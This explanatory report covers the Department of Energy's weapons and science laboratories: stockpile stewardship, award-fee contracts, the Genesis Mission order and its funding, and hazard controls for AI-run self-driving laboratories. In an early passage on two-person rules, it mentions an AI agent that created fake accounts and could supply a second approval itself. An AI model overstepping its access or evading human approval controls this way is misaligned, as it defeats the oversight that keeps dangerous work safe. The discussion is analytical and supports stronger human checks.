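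The nuclear weapons program has been wary of giving software this role. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety Manual* (2009) forbade relying on software to keep a weapon safe during electrical testing unless there was a separate means of verification. It also required designers to ensure that a tester's software could not bypass a safety feature. The 2026 order is slightly more open on the two-person rule because it allows "other means" of achieving the strict form of coverage if a safety evaluation approves them. The 2009 manual had no such clause, though its two-person rules are otherwise almost identical. The order doesn't specify the means, so it leaves open whether an AI observer could qualify.

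For now, an AI fits better as a third observer that can halt the work but can't approve it. If it wrongly stops a session, the company loses some time, whereas a wrong approval could allow the weights to leak. The access system must also verify that both approvers are human, for instance by requiring each to use a physical key in person. Otherwise an agent that can create fake accounts, as Claude Mythos 5 did, could give the second approval itself.

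## Why did the weapons laboratories take on other missions, and what are they paid to do?

The surety tradition developed at laboratories that mainly designed new warheads and tested them underground in Nevada. The last test took place on 23 September 1992. The Soviet Union had collapsed, the military was cancelling warheads rather than ordering new ones, and Congress was about to suspend testing. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia together still employed more than 20,000 people, and politicians began to ask what purpose that workforce served.

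The laboratories' leaders argued that weapons would need more science if nobody could test them, and this became the case for stockpile stewardship. They also argued that the same physicists and engineers could help industry, work on energy and biology, and solve problems for other agencies. The government paid for both kinds of work, but stewardship has had much steadier support.

### Replacing explosions with computers

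Weapon designers had used computer models for decades, but they tuned adjustable numbers in the models until the results matched a test. Tuning works fairly well for a weapon that closely resembles one already tested. It helps much less with a 30-year-old warhead whose parts have cracked or corroded unevenly, because the model then has to simulate the explosion in three dimensions and get the underlying physics right. In the mid-1990s the department therefore began paying manufacturers to build much faster computers, under a programme called the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative.

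Sandia's first machine under the programme passed a trillion calculations per second at the end of 1996. By 2008 Los Alamos had a machine a thousand times faster. In 2024 Livermore's El Capitan reached about 1.7 billion billion calculations per second, some 1.6 million times as fast as the Sandia machine.

A sceptic could object that stewardship has no natural end, since a better model can always use a bigger computer. Mello made much the same complaint about the laboratories' new facilities in 1995. But stewardship has sometimes produced results inconvenient for the people paid to do it. In 2006, research at Los Alamos and Livermore indicated that plutonium pits age more slowly than many had feared. JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, reviewed the work and concluded that, judging by plutonium ageing alone, most types of primary had a minimum lifetime of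 more than 100 years. This finding weakened the case for a large new pit factory.

Stewardship is still the official policy. The administration's fiscal year 2027 budget request has no line for nuclear testing, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026).

### Industry, energy, biology and other agencies

The weapons laboratories began taking on other missions before the Cold War ended. Sandia moved into solar power and other energy research after the oil crisis of the 1970s. Los Alamos and Livermore had long studied how radiation damages genes, and the Energy Department used that experience to help start the Human Genome Project in the 1980s.

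Congress, worried about Japanese competition, pushed the laboratories to work with industry. A 1989 law made technology transfer a mission of the weapons laboratories and let contractor-run laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements, under which a company and a laboratory share the work and often the cost. In the best-known success, a group of chipmakers led by Intel agreed in 1997 to pay Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley about $250 million to develop a way of printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Manufacturers now use later versions of that technology to make the most advanced computer chips, including those that run AI models.

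Other agencies also became large customers. Livermore and Los Alamos built a system for detecting airborne pathogens and deployed it at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The law that created the Department of Homeland Security that year gave the department access to the national laboratories. Supporters of such work argue that it helps the weapons programme by attracting scientists who would not come to work only on warheads and by keeping rare skills in use. The counterargument is that a laboratory willing to work on almost anything may lose focus on the work it must do well.

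### What the reviews recommended

The best-known review of the laboratories in the 1990s came from a task force under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had asked it to propose futures for the laboratories, and its report, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), came out in February 1995. The task force observed that the laboratories and the department appeared to believe they could serve "an extraordinarily broad role" in science, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) in *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995). AIP's magazine, *Physics Today*, also reported that the panel opposed the Clinton administration's plan to push the laboratories into industrial partnerships to improve economic competitiveness. The laboratories' own directors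 had complained about that plan, so the laboratories were not always the ones seeking new missions.

The Galvin task force was at least as critical of the department. Yarris (1995) reported to Lawrence Berkeley's staff, in *Galvin Task Force releases findings on DOE's national laboratories*, that the task force had concluded that government ownership and operation of the laboratories did not work well, and that the department should pay for results without telling the laboratories how to get them. The task force wanted to hand the laboratories to a new corporation, which Congress never created, and to move some of Livermore's nuclear weapons work to Los Alamos over about five years. Later in 1995, President Clinton decided to keep all three weapons laboratories, partly so that Livermore and Los Alamos could check each other's judgements about weapons that neither could test.

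GAO agreed with part of the diagnosis, telling Congress in March 1995 testimony (*Department of Energy*) that the laboratories lacked clearly defined missions and were poorly coordinated. But the reviewers of the 1990s did not agree on a remedy. *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the result as "a mountain of incompatible recommendations".

The 2014 panel led by Augustine and Mies found that relations between NNSA and its contractors were dysfunctional. It traced many of the problems to a loss of attention from national leaders after the Cold War, and recommended ending NNSA's semi-autonomous status and putting the weapons programme back under a stronger Secretary. A year later, a commission created by Congress to study the effectiveness of all 17 laboratories, led by Jared Cohon and TJ Glauthier, counted more than 50 earlier reviews over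 four decades. Its members were much less worried than Galvin's about the breadth of the laboratories' work. They considered work for other agencies a legitimate use of the laboratories, and thought the main problem was that the department had stopped trusting its contractors.

All three groups wanted Washington to set goals and leave the methods to the laboratories. The department's recent emphasis on results over procedures matches 20 years of expert advice. But those reviewers mostly complained about the cost and delay of federal supervision, and they gave their advice when the safety board still had the access it asked for.

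### From weapons computing to AI

The laboratories came to AI largely through simulation. A detailed simulation of a fusion experiment can occupy a supercomputer for days. Researchers can run many thousands of simulations that need less computing, train a neural network on the results, and use the network to estimate the outcome of a new design in a fraction of a second. Livermore did this before the December 2022 shot at its National Ignition Facility that released more fusion energy than the laser had delivered to the target. Its model, which the team had also corrected with data from real experiments, estimated a better than 70 per cent chance of success for that design. One success can't show whether that estimate was accurate, but the method clearly used AI to extend work that stewardship already funded.

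Hardware also contributed to this shift. The department built three exascale computers, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second: Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Livermore. All three get most of their speed from graphics processors or similar chips, the kind AI companies use to train models. Only El Capitan belongs to the weapons programme, but the Office of Science and NNSA developed much of the software together.

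In 2019 Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley held a series of meetings on AI for science, which drew more than 1,000 people and led to a report in 2020. The weapons laboratories joined a further round of workshops in 2022, and the resulting 2023 report also covered energy and national security. Scientists at the laboratories wrote both reports, which recommended large new programmes for the laboratories to carry out. The reports are good evidence of what the laboratories wanted to do, but not independent evidence that the country needed it.

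In July 2024 the department turned these ideas into a proposal called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The department would prepare its scientific data for training, build larger AI computers, develop models that were "safe, secure and trustworthy", and apply them to science, energy and security. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill that would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. Congress did not pass it, but much of the plan returned 16 months later in the Genesis Mission, under a president of the other party.

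### Is AI the laboratories' new reason to exist?

The weapons laboratories lost their main job in 1992 and have since offered to help with one national problem after another, so it is easy to suspect that AI may be the latest. If so, the laboratories would have a strong incentive to please AI companies and little reason to slow them down.

For the three weapons laboratories, the budget is strong evidence against this theory. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026), the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) and a bill summary from the House Appropriations Committee.

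| Account | Fiscal year 2026, enacted | Fiscal year 2027, requested | Fiscal year 2027, House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA weapons activities | $20.38 billion | $27.44 billion | $22.07 billion |
| Office of Science | $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | $8.53 billion |
| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | none | $1.20 billion | none |

The weapons request is about 23 times the request for the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, the new office that runs the Genesis Mission. The proposed increase for weapons alone is nearly six times that office's request. These comparisons leave out some Genesis spending, because the Office of Science also pays for parts of the mission. But even if the Office of Science's entire $1.1 billion computing programme is added to the new office's request, the weapons request is still about 12 times the total. NNSA expects its weapons budget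 to keep growing, to $29.7 billion in fiscal year 2031.

The weapons laboratories now have more weapons work than they can easily handle. The Congressional Research Service reports that NNSA is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once and wants 65 per cent more money for production facilities. In 2025 Deputy Secretary James Danly wrote to NNSA's acting administrator that he was "increasingly concerned" about the agency's ability to deliver production capabilities, and ordered a special study of how it makes plutonium pits, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Deputy Secretary ‘Concerned,’ Orders Plutonium Special Study in Letter to NNSA*. Los Alamos is currently the only laboratory that makes pits for the stockpile.

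The laboratories' spending on weapons work is harder to compare because contractors track costs differently. Since fiscal year 2019, GAO has made 28 recommendations to the department and NNSA about financial reporting.

The suspicion is more plausible for the science laboratories. The administration proposed to cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion and give the new AI office $1.2 billion, so the Under Secretary for Science's total funding would rise by about 1 per cent. Biological and environmental research would lose 54 per cent of its budget. The White House wants to spend the $1.2 billion on seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, neither of which designs weapons. A biologist or materials scientist at one of these laboratories has a good reason to describe next year's project as AI.

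Congress may not approve the plan. The administration wanted to take the $1.2 billion from unspent infrastructure funds, but the House committee left that transfer out of its bill. The committee also reversed most of the proposed cut to biological and environmental research and asked for more AI work, including Genesis, within a larger science budget. Picon (2026), in *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill*, still describes the bill as a vision of a department more focused on nuclear weapons, AI and computing than ever before. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 12 November. Meanwhile, the department has been operating under a stopgap measure that runs until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

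### What the contracts reward

The government reimburses a management and operating contractor for the cost of running a laboratory and pays a fee on top. The fee, usually a small percentage of the laboratory's budget, is the contractor's profit. NNSA typically guarantees part of the fee and makes the rest depend on a yearly evaluation.

Before each fiscal year, NNSA issues a performance plan for each laboratory. The plan sets weighted goals for the weapons programme, other nuclear security work, science and engineering, and operations. At the end of the year, federal officials rate the contractor on every goal, and a senior official decides the fee. On the government's standard scale, a rating of "Excellent" earns 91 to 100 per cent of the available award fee, "Very Good" 76 to 90 per cent, "Good" 51 to 75 per cent, "Satisfactory" no more than 50 per cent and "Unsatisfactory" nothing.

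Weapons delivery and science each have their own goal, but safety usually shares the operations goal with security, buildings, finance and other matters, which reduces its effect on the award fee. Suppose operations carries 30 per cent of the fee and safety accounts for a quarter of that. If the contractor's safety score fell from 95 to 50 while everything else stayed the same, the contractor would lose about 3.4 per cent of its award fee. On a fee of $40 million, that is less than $1.4 million. The contractor could easily lose more if a manager stopped a late weapons project over a safety concern.

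The Office of Science uses a different formula for its laboratories. Science scores determine what percentage of the fee the contractor can earn, and a multiplier based on operations scores, which include safety, can then reduce it. Excellent research can't make up for a low multiplier, but safety is only one part of the operations score.

A standard clause in the department's contracts also lets it take back some or all of the fee after a safety or security failure, regardless of the yearly scores. The clause has traditionally allowed a reduction of up to 10 per cent for the least serious class of failure and between 26 and 100 per cent for the worst.

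A serious failure can cost a contractor most of its annual fee. In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the department's underground repository in New Mexico. Workers had packed the waste with an organic cat litter that reacted with nitrate salts in the drum. The release contaminated part of the repository and closed it for nearly three years. NNSA paid the laboratory's contractor, Los Alamos National Security, about $6 million for that year out of a possible $63 million. The company later failed to earn the extra years it needed to keep its contract. The department opened the contract to competition, and Triad took over in November 2018.

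This was a real penalty, but it came after the accident, and the lost fee was far smaller than the hundreds of millions of dollars the government spent on recovery. The University of California, a partner in the old consortium, is also a partner in Triad. Both the Augustine-Mies panel and the 2015 commission recommended replacing award fees with fixed ones. They thought that competing for points each year distracted managers from the mission, and that the department could hold contractors accountable in other ways, such as by deciding whether to extend their contracts.

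Weapons contractors normally receive high marks. For fiscal year 2025, contractors across the weapons complex mostly earned "Excellent" or "Very Good" ratings and award fees near or above 90 per cent, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*, though NNSA flagged risks from old infrastructure, staffing and project management. Less than three weeks after that fiscal year ended, the safety board reported its findings about retaliation at Sandia and faulty gauges at Kansas City. Contractors can evidently do well in these evaluations while outside inspectors find serious weaknesses at some of their sites.

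### Money the laboratories direct themselves

Laboratory-directed research and development is the one substantial source of money that scientists at the laboratories have for ideas no sponsor has ordered. Each laboratory charges every programme a small percentage of its costs and spends the proceeds on projects it selects itself. Congress limits the total, and the ceiling has moved between 4 and 8 per cent of a laboratory's budget. At 6 per cent, a laboratory with a qualifying budget of $3 billion could spend $180 million a year.

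The current rules are in the Department of Energy's order *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), which Danly signed on 5 August, the same day the department approved its revised order on weapon surety. The research order gives laboratory directors "broad flexibility". Projects must be at the forefront of science and relevant to the department's missions, and they should normally be fairly small and last no more than 36 months. Individual researchers or small teams should propose a significant number of them. The federal site office authorises the programme as a whole but does not have to agree to any single project. The laboratory must submit its plan for approval only every five years, unless it significantly changes how it selects projects.

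AI does not appear in the order, so a director can use the money to speed up research with AI, to study the dangers of AI models, or for neither. Laboratories can also spend it on cooperative agreements with companies, but not to top up work that the department or another customer already funds. Outside those agreements, a project generally can't depend on other money to reach its technical goals. A two-year study of whether frontier models can help someone build a weapon would probably qualify if nobody else was paying for it, but a permanent group that tested every new model would need a sponsor.

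## What does the Genesis Mission require, and what does it say about safety?

Laboratory directors have much less choice about the Genesis Mission than about their discretionary research money. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) sets out what the Energy Secretary must build, by when, and on what terms outsiders may take part. It sets detailed security requirements but none for the safety of the AI systems or the experiments they run.

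### What the order requires

The main requirement, in section 3, is a shared computing system called the American Science and Security Platform. To build it, the Secretary must combine the laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, federal scientific data, simulation tools and foundation models (large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks). The platform must also provide AI agents that "explore design spaces, evaluate experimental outcomes, and automate workflows", and tools for partly or fully automated experiments and manufacturing.

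Section 4 requires a list of at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The President's science adviser then coordinates a longer list with other agencies, and participating agencies must use the platform to work on those challenges, as far as the law and their budgets allow. Under Section 5, which covers partners, the Secretary must draw up standard agreements, decide who owns inventions (including those from AI-directed experiments) and apply the "highest standards of vetting" to users. Section 6 requires a yearly report to the President.

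| Deadline | What the Secretary must do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Send the science adviser at least 20 challenges | The department published 26 on 12 February |
| 90 days (22 February) | Identify available computers, storage and networks | The order does not require publication |
| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first data and models; plan how to add outside data securely | The order does not require publication |
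| 240 days (22 July) | Review robotic laboratories | The order does not require publication |
| 270 days (21 August) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | The department showed a working platform on 22 July |
| One year (24 November) | Send the President the first yearly report | The order does not require publication |

The department appears to have met the 270-day deadline with 30 days to spare. FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals* reports that Gil promised in January that the department would meet it. The challenge list came out 20 days after its deadline, but the science adviser may have received it on time.

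The longer list was probably late. The adviser had 30 days to review the first list and coordinate the expansion. After the spring deadline for grant applications, *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, still described challenges linked to other agencies' data as under consideration. The Department of Energy says more than 15 agencies eventually produced the expanded list. Outsiders can't easily check whether the other deadlines were met, because the Secretary can meet them without publishing anything.

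### Security but not safety

The words "safe", "safety" and "hazard" do not appear in the White House order. "Risk" appears twice, both times in the term "risk-based" and about protecting data and computers. "Security", "secure" and "cybersecurity" appear more than a dozen times. The order requires the Secretary to follow rules on classification and supply chains, protect privacy and trade secrets, and hold outside partners to export controls.

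In nuclear surety terms, these measures cover security but not accidents or errors. The order does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, to limit what an agent may do in a laboratory, or to keep a person in charge of an experiment. The yearly report must cover the platform's users, research results and partnerships, but it need not cover accidents or near misses. The review of robotic laboratories comes closest to addressing safety, because it must consider the "technical and operational standards needed", which could include safety standards.

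The order arguably had no need to mention safety at facilities, because Section 7 requires the department to follow existing law. A plutonium workshop still needs an approved safety basis whether a person or an AI agent plans the work. But a safety basis analyses the hazards of a facility, so it is a poor guide to the risks of a biology model that could help someone design a pathogen. Brevity alone doesn't explain the omission, because the order does restate existing obligations on classification, privacy and export controls. The department had already asked for safe models in its FASST proposal in 2024.

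### From the order to 297 projects

The order provided no funding. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million of awards, mostly to its own laboratories. They included $30 million for Argonne to lead a consortium on self-improving scientific models, and $40 million for four laboratories to build the American Science Cloud, which will host models and data. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) points out that some of the competitions for these awards had opened in 2024. Part of the total therefore went to earlier AI work under a new name.

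*Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, the Department of Energy's list of 26 challenges, often presents safety as something AI will deliver. "Delivering Nuclear Energy That Is Faster, Safer, Cheaper" aims to develop reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. It sets no numerical target for safety, although it specifies explainable AI and workflows that keep people involved. In the biotechnology challenge, AI would "guide autonomous experimentation" towards designing organisms on demand. The description names biosecurity as a field that would benefit, but does not mention checking whether the resulting models could help someone do harm.

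In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited teams to compete for $293.76 million. Small teams could win $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months (Phase I), and large teams could win $6 million to $15 million over three years (Phase II). Phase I teams must show a research workflow that uses AI, with "concrete evaluation of the potential for AI advantage", according to the department's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026). After six months, officials decide whether each project may compete for Phase II.

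According to the copy of the call in Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, the call's administrative provisions do not apply to the national laboratories, which do the work under their existing contracts. The safety conditions on a laboratory's Genesis project therefore come mainly from its contract and the contract's DOE directives, which the department can loosen.

The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times as many as for its next largest call, as Gil told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*. It chose 278, or about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear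 energy.

At the same July summit, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* describes this as part of an effort to reshape federal science spending, so agencies may already have had much of that money for research. Industry's pledges, mostly computing and access to models, had grown to $2.5 billion by November.

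In October the department added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six more in Phase I. It put the first-year total at 297, although the announced batches add up to 296. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" where the July announcement used "AI". Only the wording seems to have changed, since several of the projects still have "AI" in their titles. One project, led by Lawrence Berkeley, will develop a system to design and run particle accelerators autonomously. In the announcement, the department promises that the system will do this "faster and more efficiently" and mentions no limits on what it may do. A press release is weak evidence about a project's actual controls, but it shows which qualities the department chose to advertise.

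### The weapons side

Ten of the 26 challenges concern nuclear systems, by Power Magazine's count. Some concern civilian work, such as reactors and the clean-up of old sites. Others belong to the weapons programme, including "Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence" and "Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise". The second title presents fewer rules and more safety as compatible goals. They can be if the rules removed are useless, but the title doesn't specify how to identify those rules.

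The mission is also meant to help keep the stockpile safe and reliable. A Department of Energy fact sheet briefly describes this work but does not address whether the AI used for it would itself have to meet anything like surety standards.

NNSA has its own funding for AI. The budget law of July 2025 gave it $115 million to speed up its work with AI. A week after the Genesis launch, NNSA asked outside organisations for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security".

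Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the projects chosen in July. The subjects include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). Six of the department's offices issued the call, and NNSA was not one of them, so the weapons laboratories are doing this work for the department's civilian side, much as Argonne or Oak Ridge would. The projects are little evidence of how weapon designers use AI on warheads, and a partner who joins one should not assume that Sandia's surety engineers will review it.

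### Gil's case for speed

Gil's main argument is competition with China. Four days after the order, Gil (2025) told staff in *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* to expect "an urgency that will feel deeply uncomfortable". The letter describes a race that the United States "must and will win" and does not mention safety. In December Gil told the House Science Committee that AI models can speed up some work by 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times. Gil argued that an adversary that adopted such methods first would be 1,000 times better rather than 10 per cent better.

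*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that in April Gil also warned of "strategic surprise", meaning that a rival might make an advance from which the United States could not recover. On this view, delay is a security risk, and a laboratory that spends an extra year on precautions may make the country less safe. That argument deserves serious attention from people who worry about AI accidents, since the laboratories exist partly to prevent such surprises.

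The large speed-ups are plausible for single steps, such as replacing a long simulation with a trained model. They say much less about whole projects. If a step takes up a share *s* of a project's time and AI makes it *k* times faster, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If simulation takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes it 1,000 times faster, the whole project runs only 1.25 times as fast, because people still have to build the equipment, prepare the samples and interpret the results. AI would have to speed up slightly more than half of the work 1,000-fold to double the project's pace. This helps to explain why the order includes robotic experiments and manufacturing, where an error can injure someone, as well as computing.

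The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that AI competition is a long race to spread the technology through research and industry, not a sprint, and that the country that spreads it best will gain the advantage. Gil partly agrees, since Genesis also aims to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI. If Ding is right, a few months of delay for safety tests would do little harm, but a serious accident that made scientists distrust the tools could do a lot.

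Gil has been more measured with the laboratories' own scientists. At Brookhaven in February, he said that the department was not doing this "because we're AI lovers" and that some problems are not suited to AI because they lack the data, according to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026).

### Is other science paying for it?

The most common complaint is that the department has taken the money from other research. In *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, written for Granted AI, a company that advises grant applicants, Griffin (2026) reports that the department was moving nearly 10 per cent of the Office of Science's $8.4 billion budget to Genesis grants. Ten per cent would be about $840 million, almost three times the March call, which five other offices also joined. Either the figure includes other Genesis spending or it is too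 high.

According to IFP's more reliable account, most of the money for the December awards and the March call came from the department's regular annual budget or from laboratory-directed research and development. Some was new money from the July 2025 law, which provided $150 million for civilian AI research in addition to NNSA's share.

Whether this counts as diversion depends on what the regular money would otherwise have paid for. Applying the Genesis label to AI competitions that had opened in 2024 took nothing further from other fields. But the rest of the regular money did reduce what was left for other grants, unless officials had already set it aside for AI. A smaller overall budget can't explain that reduction, since Congress raised the Office of Science's funding for fiscal year 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept. of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding*.

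In an interview for Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil rejected reports that the office was diverting research funds. In his favor, universities lead most of the new projects, so an academic who loses an ordinary grant may win a Genesis one. But a Genesis grant is an imperfect substitute, because nine months of funding does not cover a doctorate and a physicist whose work has no use for AI can't apply.

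The administration's 2027 budget request gives critics a stronger case. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the request would cut the division that funds materials and chemistry research by 20 per cent, and high-energy and nuclear physics by 9 per cent each. Most of those cuts would fall on research rather than running facilities. But the $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office would come from money meant for hydrogen projects, so it would not directly reduce science grants. "We can't abandon the rest of science," an observer of the department told the journalist Adrian Cho when the department set up its new offices.

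Others criticise the administration's wider treatment of science. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomed the March call but objected that the administration also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation by 55 per cent. Representative Deborah Ross, who supports the mission, complained at the December hearing that the administration had cancelled billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists". Losing staff could hurt Genesis itself, because preparing its data takes scientists who know each field. Gil told the same hearing that data is "the heart of the equation" and that people must prepare it "discipline by discipline".

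Congress has not settled how much funding Genesis will get. Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request, and a Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Gil told Wilkinson in November, "We are limited by funding," but insisted that the programme was making good progress.

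### How would anyone know that productivity had doubled?

Doubling American scientific productivity in ten years means growth of about 7 per cent a year. In his letter, Gil promises to double it at the national laboratories in five years, or nearly 15 per cent a year. Neither rate means much without an agreed unit of scientific productivity and a starting value, which the order doesn't supply.

In December 2025 Gil proposed tracking computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and how many scientists adopt them. Most of these measure research inputs or use of the tools. A laboratory could double its computing power without discovering anything more. Publication counts, which the yearly report must cover, can also mislead, because AI can help people write more papers about the same number of findings.

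IFP recommends choosing a handful of goals with measurable outcomes, such as a stated cut in the cost of nuclear clean-up, noting that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26. The reactor challenge already comes close to this because it has targets for time and cost. A safety target would be just as easy to write, such as a maximum rate of serious errors in AI-drafted designs that human reviewers then check.

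The results so far are mainly tools. In December Gil described workflows in which supercomputers run experiments and act on the results. By February researchers at Brookhaven had trained a model for nuclear and particle physics on collider data, and reported that its performance improved as the model and its training data grew, which was the pattern Gil was looking for. The platform followed in July. In November Gil told Wilkinson that a "huge amount of effort" was still needed to make existing data usable by AI.

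It is too early to expect much from the teams chosen in July. A Phase I team that began work in August will reach its six-month review in February 2027, or in May if it uses the longest extension.

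## What controls the hazards when an AI directs experiments?

Some Genesis teams are building AI that runs physical experiments. Carnegie Mellon University's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* describes a project with Argonne and Livermore in which AI agents will operate several robotic laboratories at once "with minimal human involvement". In these self-driving laboratories, software chooses the next experiment, robots run it, and the software learns from the result. In an ordinary laboratory, a chemist who notices a flask overheating can step in. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, argues that designers must build such judgement into the system because there may be no one present to intervene.

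### From choosing an experiment to updating the model

A scientist first sets the goal, such as a high yield, and the settings that the software may vary. A statistical model then predicts the result of each possible experiment and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The software ranks the candidates, often with a score like this:

score = predicted result + *k* × uncertainty

The number *k* sets how much weight the search gives to uncertainty. Suppose that experiment A closely resembles earlier runs and has a predicted yield of 70 per cent, give or take 5. Experiment B is unlike anything the laboratory has tried, and its predicted yield is 55 per cent, give or take 20. With *k* = 2, A scores 80 and B scores 95, so the software picks B. This makes scientific sense, because B's result will improve the model more. But it also draws the laboratory towards untried conditions, where people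 probably know least about the hazards.

Software then turns the choice into commands for the robots, such as how much liquid to dispense and how long to heat it. Instruments measure the product, another program interprets the measurements, and the model uses the result to choose again. In newer systems, a language model does some of this work, such as writing the robots' commands. *Safe-SDL* identifies a "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" at this point, meaning that a command can be valid code and still cause an explosion.

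### What people approve at four laboratories

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has the clearest rule. A person verifies the instructions from its AutoLabs system before a robot runs them, according to *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such systems. AutoLabs turns a chemist's goal into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robotic workstation that handles chemicals. The software checks its own work, but *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that it still needs an expert in the loop.

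The same laboratory's work on microbes leaves less time for that. The Department of Energy's *Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories* describes BacterAI, software that explores what microbes need to grow and issues new experiments "in minutes rather than days". Having a person approve every round would lose much of the time saved. Pacific Northwest is also setting up a team of specialists in autonomous experiments, which one of its officials calls the "pit crew", according to GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Enters a Storming Phase Under the Genesis Mission*.

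A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley, mixes inorganic powders and bakes them in furnaces. It opened in 2023 with three robotic arms, eight furnaces and capacity for up to 200 samples a day, according to Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*. In its first big trial, researchers gave it a list of target compounds and it worked on its own for 17 days. People therefore approved the targets and the equipment in advance, but not each recipe.

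Argonne's Polybot makes thin films of electronic polymers (plastics that conduct electricity) from solution, so its hazards include solvents. Scientists decide which properties to pursue and which settings the software may vary. Oak Ridge's INTERSECT links robots, instruments and computers, so its hazards depend on what a team connects to it. Both laboratories won awards in October 2026 to build testbeds for laboratory robots. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) mentions safety in describing both projects but doesn't specify which steps a person must approve.

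### The dispute over A-Lab's materials

In 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the system had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted, or 71 per cent. A critique the next year concluded that it had discovered no new materials, Chemistry World reported. Critics also doubted that the system had identified its products correctly. It relied on X-ray diffraction, and an unusual diffraction pattern can come from either a new material or a mixture of two known ones, according to the Northwestern University magazine Helix.

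In January 2026 the journal published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-examined the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding the evidence for four inconclusive. If the removed compound also comes off the list of targets, the success rate falls to about 63 per cent. That is still a good result for a robot working alone, but the claim that had attracted most of the attention, that it had made dozens of new materials, did not hold up.

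An AI agent now interprets A-Lab's results and proposes the next round of experiments, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

Misidentifying a product also affects safety, because the error carries into the laboratory's next choice of experiment and the contents of the crucible are no longer certain. This matters fairly little for powders that are stable in air, and much more for compounds that might react with water or decompose when heated.

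### Integrated Safety Management

The department already has a general method for controlling hazards at work, which it applies to its laboratories through contract clauses. The Department of Energy's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011) sets out five steps that people repeat as a cycle:

1. Define the scope of the work.
2. Analyse the hazards.
3. Develop controls and put them in place.
4. Confirm readiness and work within the controls.
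5. Collect feedback and improve.

Laboratories can adjust the rigour to the hazard, so changing a light bulb doesn't need the same analysis as handling plutonium. The method remained in place, at least formally, after the department rewrote its safety directives in August 2026. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which reflects changes made that month, still lists the order on Integrated Safety Management.

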